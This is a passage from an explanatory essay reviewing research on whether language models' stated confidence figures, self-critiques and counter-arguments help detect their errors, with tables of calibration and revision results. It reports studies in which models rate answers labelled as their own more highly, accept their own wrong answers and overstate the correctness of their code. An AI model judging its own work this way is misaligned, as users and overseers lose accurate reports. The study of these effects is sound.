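So a part of the internal state that is specific to stated confidence can change the decision. Kumaran claims that the printed number and the decision both draw on the same state, which doesn't mean that the number causes the decision. The result comes from a single model, because the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

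A stated "90%" is therefore closer to "I would stand by this answer" than to "nine in ten answers like this are right". It is still some evidence about errors, since the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every test. But across all of Kumaran's tests, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.77, which ranges from about chance to moderately good.

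### A figure after every step

Some systems prompt the model for a confidence figure after each step of a long solution, because a drop might show where the reasoning went wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested this on four small open models, using maths problems that each model solved on some attempts and failed on others. After each step, the model rated both that step and the solution so far. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions. It had a reference solution but could not see the ratings.

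At the first error, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its errors and 4.1% of matching correct steps, a likelihood ratio of about 2, but more than nine in ten of its errors had no such drop. The other three models had drops of this size at no more than 1.6% of errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561.

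Theron then cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, inserted a confidence of either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same with correct solutions to test the effect of inserted doubt when there was no error. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right final answer.

| Model | Own confidence at first error | After an error: 95% inserted | After an error: 10% inserted | After a correct step: 95% inserted | After a correct step: 10% inserted |
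|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low confidence figure is the clearest case of doubt that helps models correct errors but doesn't reliably show whether they have made one. Inserting "10%" raised the rate of later correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points, although it didn't identify the error. The largest gain, Phi-4's, comes from only 25 problems. But the models hardly ever wrote a low figure themselves, and when Theron inserted one after a correct step, the models often abandoned sound work. Adding an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50% increased most of the gains, but it also increased Llama's loss on correct solutions from 13.0 to 22.8 points.

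Inserting doubt therefore pays only if it lands on real errors often enough. If a share p of the flagged steps are wrong, then

net gain = p × (gain after errors) − (1 − p) × (loss after correct steps)

For Llama without the extra instruction, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss 13.0, so the break-even share is 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. It is 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. Ratings that barely beat chance are too inaccurate for deciding which answers to doubt, so an outside checker has to do it. Larger models, or models trained to reason, might monitor themselves better, but Theron tested neither. Theron also didn't ask for the rating in a separate pass, after the model had stopped writing the solution.

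### Whose answer it is

A confidence figure requested after an answer also depends on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and an answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and then asked for a confidence rating. The six open models gave a percentage 18.1 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 26.8 points, which seems to be the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 26%. GPT-5.2 had gaps of 11.2 points on the percentage scale and 22.2 on the verbal scale.

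Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an *ownership bias*. They suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as evidence for it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would push the other way, since it should make a model more confident in an answer that the user supplied. The size of the bias varies greatly: for percentages it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. (The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the placement may not explain all of it.)

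The remedy is to paste the question and answer into a new message, as if the user had supplied the answer, and ask how likely it is to be correct. In the multiple-choice test, this lowered the ECE of percentages by 0.179 on average. That probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers asked about each of the four options. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and anything that lowered confidence on every answer would have improved calibration. ECE also fell on three other tests, but by less, including by 0.148 on a version of the same questions without options.

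They did not report AUROCs, so it is unclear whether the remedy helps find errors. Encouragingly, confidence in some wrong answers was near zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it appeared to be the model's. But the ratings of right and wrong answers mostly overlapped. The remedy takes almost no effort and should give more sensible figures, but a user who needs to rank answers still has to test it.

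### Longer reasoning and a second look

Evidence is mixed on whether a model gives a better confidence figure when it reasons for longer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found reasoning models better calibrated than comparable non-reasoning ones in 33 of 36 settings. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (EACL 2026), Mei, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within the same models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

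These results are consistent if reasoning improves the confidence figure mainly where it improves the answer. Many SimpleQA questions require a fact that the model either has or lacks, and further reasoning can make a guess look better supported without making it true. A high figure after long reasoning therefore deserves more trust on a problem that can be worked out than on an obscure date. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 unpublished questions covering puzzles, calculations, word recall and facts unavailable to it. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort (0.121).

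Mei and colleagues also tried *introspective uncertainty quantification*, in which a new session receives the question, the answer and the reasoning behind it, and gives a fresh confidence figure without changing the answer. In their example, a model gives 1961, with 75% confidence, as the year of an artwork that Jasper Johns commissioned from Richard Serra. The correct year is 1969. In the new session, the model identifies that the reasoning relies on guesses from the artists' biographies, and lowers the figure to 20%.

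The instructions made a difference. A neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened the average ECE, while a request to find flaws improved it. The effect also varied by model: calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the most critical version, which also hid the first figure, ECE improved on the two harder sets of questions and worsened slightly on an easier one. That is what one would expect if looking for flaws lowers confidence on right and wrong answers alike, and the reported measures can't rule this out. (A later section returns to this problem with agents that look for bugs before giving a figure.)

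### Choosing a format and recognising failure

For routine questions, asking for the confidence figure in the same reply as the answer is a reasonable default. When ChatGPT gave a single guess in the 2023 experiments, its same-reply figures had a lower expected calibration error than its second-reply figures on all three sets of questions (0.068 against 0.131 on trivia, for example), though this evidence is old and concerns calibration. When an answer matters more, presenting it as the user's own in a new conversation avoids the ownership bias. That conversation should contain little else, because models in *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave the maximum confidence score significantly more often when the prompt carried extra context. Confidence figures after every step are useful for triggering a recheck only if something other than the model chooses which steps get low figures.

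It is less clear whether to ask for numbers or words. Tian and colleagues found that numbers worked at least as well as phrases such as "likely". But in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, compared with 14% when it used words and 27% when it could abstain. Anyone who has a set of marked answers can test both formats.

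The tone of the request should stay neutral and constant. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question, and all three raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its relation to the token probabilities. Telling the model to report its internal probabilities did not help. Any examples in the prompt should have different confidence scores, because identical scores led the models to repeat nearly the same figure.

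The most common sign of failure is that confidence figures cluster near the top of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small models gave 95% or more on over 87% of questions. Larger models also cluster their figures. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases, GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and the six models tested each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. But their AUROCs remained fairly high, so clustered figures can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

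For example, suppose that a model marks 68 of the 100 answers from the first section "100%" and the other 32 "95%". If 20 of the 30 errors are among the 95s, an answer marked "95%" is wrong 63% of the time and one marked "100%" is wrong 15% of the time. Both figures are badly overconfident if read literally. But as a flag for errors, "95%" has a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. A user who knew these error rates would treat "95%" as a serious warning.

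Figures can also spread out and still be poor. In *ConfidenceBench*, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, or between 80% and 100%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.367. Guessing at random and always saying "25%" would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, was right more often at higher figures, and scored 0.103. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good figures, so it doesn't isolate discrimination. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. A later section covers such rules as training rewards.

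Confidence figures that are too weak to read as probabilities can still be useful as weights. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. The most common answer was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's stated score from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%. The weighting has no effect if the model gives every answer the same score.

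## Asking the model to criticise its own answer

A critique can be more useful than a confidence figure such as 60%, because it may point to a particular line of the working that the user can check. Usually, the model answers, criticises its answer, and then answers again with the critique in view. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* if the model gets no outside help, such as search results, the output of a program, or a hint about whether the first answer was right.

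Comparing the first and last answers with an answer key gives four possible outcomes. A wrong answer becomes right, a right answer becomes wrong, a right answer stays right, or the model is wrong both times. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, turns these outcomes into two rates:

recovery rate = wrong answers put right ÷ all wrong first answers

harm rate = right answers spoiled ÷ all right first answers

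If a is the accuracy of the first answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

In the first section's example, the recovery rate was 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, and the harm rate was 3 ÷ 70, or about 4%. At the same rates, a model that starts at 95% accuracy would fix 2 answers in 100 and spoil about 4, so its accuracy would fall. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 90%. The higher the starting accuracy, the lower the harm rate must be relative to the recovery rate for the critique to improve accuracy.

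Revision can greatly raise a model's overall accuracy while still making many of its right answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but it also changed 44 of its 230 right answers (19%) to wrong ones. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang covered, using 29 open models.

### Early gains and the answer key

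Several early papers reported that models improved considerably by criticising their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains relied on knowing the correct answer. The earlier experimenters had stopped the process as soon as the model's answer matched the key, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

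With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, one round of self-correction lowered the model's score to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems can push it towards one of them. GPT-4, also without help, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K after one round and to 89.0% after two.

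Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model must write a sentence using a given list of words. An earlier team had reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0% after self-correction, but their critique prompt explained the task better than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any self-correction and 75.1% after it.

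Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a survey the following year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). After excluding unfair comparisons, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to give itself. Models could revise well when they received reliable feedback, but they could not reliably produce it. The researchers made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

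Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) found in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* that self-criticism improved GPT-3.5's answers on TruthfulQA but lowered its accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Self-criticism helped most where the first answers were usually wrong, which is consistent with Zhang's formula. This evidence all comes from models several generations old, but the exception for easily checked tasks has held up well.

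### Where self-correction now helps

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model. (The last was Gemini 3 Pro on some tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on others, because Google retired the first partway through.) They used six benchmarks:

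- SAT, 234 logical satisfiability problems, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task, with about 500 open-ended questions and 400 multiple-choice ones
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from which they took 200 multiple-choice questions at expert level
- the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames

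Self-correction significantly improved the five models' pooled results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT, where self-correction removed an average of 66% of the errors. Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. All five models improved on HLE, but only DeepSeek's gain (13.5% to 20.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's (16.5% to 23.5%) were statistically significant.

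Self-criticism also made some results worse, including Claude Haiku 4.5's at Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues. The model replaced its first clue in almost 99% of turns, which looks more like a habit of revising than a response to bad clues.

To see what kind of task benefits, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each of the 23 BBEH tasks for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning needed. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. But the pattern is loose. The logic-grid puzzles scored only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking, and recognising geometric shapes lost 2.1 points despite a reasoning score of 90.

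These results show how well self-correction works as a treatment. Stav and colleagues also report the share of all questions that fell into each of four outcomes. From these shares we can calculate a harm rate, the percentage of right first answers that the model abandoned, and a recovery rate, the percentage of wrong first answers that it repaired. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.0% of questions right at first and abandoned 8.5 of those 11.0 points, a harm rate of 77%. It repaired 11.0 of the 89.0 points it had wrong, a recovery rate of 12%. On SAT it abandoned none of its right answers and repaired 17.9 of 24.3 points, or 74%. Each cell in the table gives the harm rate followed by the recovery rate.

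| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6 / 50 | 24 / 15 | 35 / 12 | 63 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 74 | 24 / 14 | 38 / 20 | 77 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | <1 / 68 | 7 / 22 | 8 / 11 | 63 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | <1 / 58 | 25 / 24 | 23 / 27 | 52 / 19 |
| Gemini Pro | 0 / 100 | <1 / 9 | 3 / 25 | 27 / 16 |

The second numbers are lower bounds on the hit rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the model changed. When a model replaces one wrong answer with another, it was right to doubt the first, but the published figures group these cases with wrong answers it left alone. The true hit rate is therefore somewhere between the recovery rate and 100%.

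Even so, the HLE figures put a ceiling on what a change of answer can tell the user. Each question has one correct option, so abandoning a right answer is the same as changing it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's false-alarm rate is exactly 77%. If it also changed every one of its wrong answers, the likelihood ratio would be 100 ÷ 77, or 1.3. A user who saw it change its mind would have learned almost nothing about whether the first answer was wrong. The same ceiling is about 1.6 for Mistral Large and DeepSeek, 1.9 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The counts are small: Claude Haiku 4.5 had 22 right answers and abandoned 17.)

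The accuracy gains on HLE are also less impressive than they look. A blind guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, so a model that starts at 11% could improve just by changing its answers at random.

On SAT, the model so rarely changes a correct solution to a wrong one that a revision is strong evidence that its first answer was wrong. A formula can have several solutions, so the model may sometimes have replaced one correct solution with another, which the figures would not show. Such replacements would weaken the evidence, but the user would still have a correct answer.

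The SAT and HLE experiments differed in their prompts as well as their tasks. The SAT prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one and allowed it to declare the solution correct. The BBEH critic could reply "No errors found." The HLE critic had to identify flaws, calculation errors or incorrect assumptions, and its instructions offered no way to report that there were none. The wording may therefore have led the model to abandon some right answers. Stav and colleagues argue that the different protocols don't affect their main conclusions because they compare results only within each benchmark. That argument is fair for the accuracy gains, but it doesn't cover comparisons of harm rates across benchmarks.

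### Errors that models miss in their own work

A critic can't correct an error that it doesn't notice, and models notice fewer errors in text that appears to be their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake in two places. In one version the user's message contained it. In the other it was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, models readily corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but if the same sentence opened their own reply, they might simply end the reply there. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

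blind spot = 1 − (share put right in the model's reply ÷ share put right in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of the cases where the user made the mistake and in 28% of those where the mistake seems to be its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, since they corrected them when users made them.

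The ownership bias in confidence figures also affects grading. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave text a higher score when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another author's.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results can't show whether a model's response to "Wait" distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones. The word might also lead models to abandon correct work, as Theron's inserted low confidence figures did.

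Tsui's main experiments also differ from normal use because they measure whether a model corrects itself unprompted while still writing, whereas a user normally asks for a critique afterwards. A smaller test, on errors that models had made naturally, comes closest to the user's situation. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Planted mistakes are evidently much easier for models to spot than their own, which matters for anyone who tests critiques on planted errors.

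Moving the answer to a fresh conversation doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a new context, with no indication of who had written them. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for each model's leniency and the plausibility of its errors, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own than when it was another model's. Whatever made the model misread the image the first time probably made it misread the image again. When the models re-answered questions they had got wrong, without seeing their earlier answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Ownership bias can't explain the models' leniency towards their own errors,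 because the answers weren't labelled.

A model can also recover from an error without criticising it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working of four open reasoning models. In 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to the end of their working but still gave the correct final answer. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. The models still recovered on newly written problems, so they had not just memorised the answers.

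Phan and colleagues looked for an internal signal by subtracting the models' average activations on clean problems from those on problems where they had silently recovered. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. So a model's written criticism can leave out errors that its activations in some sense reflect.

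When the four models' own working on GSM8K reached a wrong conclusion without a planted error, they gave the correct final answer only about 5% to 11% of the time. The internal signal seems to respond far more to blatant arithmetic slips than to the kinds of error the models make themselves, so we shouldn't infer that models detect all their errors without saying so.

### Critics that find fault with correct work

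The opposite failure is to criticise an answer that is right. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on tasks that require calls to outside software, such as a search service. Each model was given the first few steps of a task, the last of which sometimes contained an error. Weaker models tended to classify correct steps as errors, which the paper calls *over-reflection*. They also missed many real errors, especially when a step used the wrong tool but filled in its inputs properly, because the software then ran without reporting an error. All the models did better on errors that produced an explicit error message.

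Much stronger models can also be too harsh. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether other systems had completed a task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The programs checked other systems' work, not the models' own answers, but the results show that a strict checker may still be poor at telling valid solutions from invalid ones.

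A small change to the request can also make a model a much harsher or more lenient critic. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), one of three grading prompts made models more likely to reject correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers added more errors than corrections.

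Telling a model to be cautious when it checks its answers can stop it from spoiling correct ones, but also from fixing wrong ones. Zhang told OLMo 3 7B to keep its answer to a maths problem unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model had the same 533 of 1,319 problems right before and after the check, and it corrected none of its 786 wrong answers.

The result also depends on whether the request implies that the answer is wrong. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers. Further tests traced such reversals to wording that told the model its earlier evaluation was incorrect. Criticism of the reasoning without such wording caused none. The exact rate is uncertain with so few answers, but it is easy to ask for criticism without implying that the answer is wrong.

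Stricter instructions may not make a critic better at telling right from wrong. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash check scientific claims against evidence under instructions that ranged from lenient to strict, some of which made it list every part of the claim first. Stricter instructions led it to catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. All the results lay along a single trade-off curve, which means the instructions changed how much doubt the model needed before it objected, while its ability to tell true claims from false ones changed little.

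### When a critique deserves attention

A critique is most useful when it names a specific, checkable fault and somebody checks it. In a SAT problem, the critic might report that one clause fails because x1 and x15 are false and x19 is true. The user can check this by looking up three values, however reliable the critic is in general. By contrast, "the reasoning may rest on unstated assumptions" could be said of any answer, and no observation would refute it.

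Noticing that something is wrong and identifying what is wrong are different abilities, so *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error separately. In *CRITICTOOL*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.6% for detecting errors but 55.7% for identifying their type. A verdict can also be right by luck. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read a weak model's correct rejections and found that in 30% to 75% of them the model had not done the work to justify the verdict. A user who acts on such a critique may rightly reject an answer but then change a part of it that was correct.

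Asking for specific faults is not enough. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns that a model told to name three flaws may name three trivial matters of style. It helps to tell the model explicitly that it may answer "no errors", and to ask where each fault is and what observation would confirm it.

The check should also draw on something other than the model's overall judgement of the answer. Jin and colleagues tested a way to do this with a single model. When its first answer disagreed with a fresh second answer, they reduced the disagreement to the smallest visible difference between the two. In a new session, the model then reported only that feature of the image, without seeing either answer, and they used a fixed rule to decide whether the observation supported the first answer.

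Among answers that the model had already accepted, this procedure caught 23.9% of the wrong ones and overturned 12.1% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2. This evidence is modest because the same model still has to read the image. Running the code, opening the cited document or recalculating the disputed line gives a check that doesn't share the model's blind spots. If none of these is possible, the critique can still suggest where to look, but it gives the user little reason to reject the answer.

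## Asking for reasons the answer could be wrong

Asking a model for reasons its answer could be wrong implies that there are some, so a model that complies will give reasons whether the answer is right or wrong. Any evidence about the answer's correctness has to come from the quality of those reasons, or from cases where the model declines to give any.

### How readily models argue against a right answer

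Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured how often models decline to argue for a wrong answer and how such arguments affect models that read them. They used seven models and 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the first stage, a model had to write the strongest possible case for each incorrect option. The instructions banned words such as "however" and required the model to argue that every other option was wrong. A model that couldn't do this had to reply instead with a code that read "I am weak".

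The models took the way out in 13.2% of cases on average, and GPT-5.1 did so in 0.1%. If declining reflected knowledge, the models should have declined far more often on questions they could answer. In fact they declined 13.5% of the time on questions they answered correctly and 11.6% on questions they got wrong. Suppose we treat a finished argument as a flag against the model's own answer. The flag then appears on 88.4% of wrong answers and 86.5% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. (The comparison is rough, because when a model had chosen a wrong option, that option was one of the three it had to defend.)

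In the second stage, the model answered the question normally in a fresh session. If the answer was right, the model then read an argument for a wrong option and answered again. The prompt stated only that the argument supported another option, not that the first answer was wrong. One version of the prompt added that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session. The table gives the share of right answers that each model changed.

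| Model | Anonymous argument | Argument labelled as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

All seven models abandoned their answers more often when the opposing argument was labelled with their own name, by 7.1 points on average. This fits the ownership bias in confidence figures, although here the text the models favoured argued against their own answers.

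These figures probably overstate the problem for models that reason at length, because Nikeghbal and colleagues switched the reasoning modes off. The arguments were also one-sided by design, whereas a user who asks for doubts usually leaves the model free to say how serious they are. The second stage covers only answers that were initially right, so it gives a false-alarm rate but no hit rate. Without both, we can't tell whether a model that changes its mind after reading such an argument was more likely to have been wrong.

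Judging the reasons by how convincing they sound doesn't seem promising either. For each question, the team picked out the ten-sentence argument that had changed the most models' answers. GPT-5.1, one of the hardest models to sway, had written 24.4% of these, and Llama 3.1 8B, the easiest, had written 3.7%. A stronger model is likely to make a better case against a right answer, whereas a user relying on quality would want that case to be worse. Length made little difference, with one-sentence arguments changing 48.4% of answers on average and ten-sentence arguments 50.2%.

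The subject of the question mattered much more. Models abandoned 20.9% of their right answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in a set of questions on moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suspect this is because mathematical answers can be verified, while questions in the humanities allow plausible arguments on several sides. If so, reasons against an answer are least informative when the user has no other way to check it.

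### What listing reasons does for people

The technique comes from research on people, who tend to be too sure of their answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For half the questions, the volunteers first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. Their confidence matched their accuracy markedly better on those questions.

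In a second experiment, with 200 people, writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, but writing one reason for it made no difference. Writing one of each improved calibration only slightly, which could be chance. The contrary reasons in that group often just qualified the supporting ones.

This looks like good support for the technique, but Koriat and colleagues also found a limitation in the first experiment when they added up the strength of the reasons on each side and compared the totals with people's confidence. The correlation was 0.56 for reasons in favour of the chosen answer and 0.00 for reasons against it. Having to look for contrary reasons seems to have made people less confident in general, but they didn't doubt an answer more when the reasons against it were strong.

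Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) suggested in *Categorical Confidence* that asking people to list reasons against their own answers may lower their confidence simply by hinting that they should, since people don't normally list such reasons. To avoid this hint, the researchers had 175 participants sort 50 questions into piles according to how sure they were, and only then give each pile a probability. The participants were still about as overconfident as people usually are.

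A model could take the same hint from the wording of a prompt, so this seems the human finding most likely to carry over. The coding agents discussed below give some direct evidence. The hint also matters for accurate models, because someone who lowers every confidence figure in response will be better calibrated on hard questions, where they were overconfident, but may become underconfident on easy ones.

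Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that asking people to consider the opposite corrected their biases more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Their experiments studied human social judgement, specifically how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. A specific instruction may well work better than an appeal to be objective in models too, since Mei and colleagues got better-calibrated figures by asking for flaws than by asking neutrally for a second look. But the technique isn't dependable even in people. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) found that listing reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case did not improve lawyers' calibration.

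Asking for too many reasons may also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told them who had won, and asked how likely that result would have seemed beforehand. Students who first listed two ways the other side could have won put it at 54% on average. Those who had to list ten put it at 68%, higher than the 58% from students who listed none. The proposed explanation is that ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people take the difficulty as a sign that there aren't many.

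Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, reported the same pattern for a real exam. A few minutes before it, students who listed twelve things that might make them do badly rated their chances at 8.0 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for those who listed three things that might make them do well and 7.0 for those who listed nothing. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, the backfire disappeared when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

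I would not build much on these numbers.

Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist presented evidence of "odd statistical patterns", according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). Journals have retracted eight of his papers. This doesn't show that the war or exam results are wrong, but the independent evidence is mixed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined many studies of this kind of effect and found a moderate one, even after correcting for publication bias. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments on a large national sample. The only one that failed to replicate was the original study of the effect, in which people who recalled twelve examples of their own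 assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six.

Whatever its size in people, the effect shouldn't reach models by the same route, since a model can write twelve reasons about as fluently as three. The user may even lose something by delegating the task. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 66 people in the group that wrote only contrary reasons, because these people had written only or mostly supporting ones, and the task was visibly hard for others too. Someone who struggles to find a reason against an answer has learned a little about the answer, while a fluent list from a model hides any such struggle. (This is an inference from the human studies, and it needs testing.)

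A model that argues against its own answer on request is also something like a devil's advocate, a group member assigned to oppose the group's view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that sincere dissenters led to more and better solutions than devil's advocates did, whether or not the others knew what the advocate really thought. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. But Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that a devil's advocate made groups less inclined to persist with a losing course of action, provided that their members had disagreed to begin with.

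These findings depend on how people respond to one another's sincerity, so there is little reason to expect them in a single model's reply. The closest equivalent to a sincere dissenter would be another model, or a fresh run of the same one, that reached a different answer without being told to disagree. Such disagreement can be evidence of an error because it doesn't appear every time.

### When confidence falls on every answer

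In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching for faults helps models tell good work from bad. They gave 100 programming tasks to agents based on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 35%, 22% and 27% of them. A second agent based on the same model then reviewed each finished change to the code and estimated the chance it was correct. Standard reviewers were far too confident, giving average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. Adversarial reviewers had to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving their estimates.

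| Model | ECE, standard | ECE, adversarial | AUROC, standard | AUROC, adversarial | Drop in confidence, working changes | Drop in confidence, failed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
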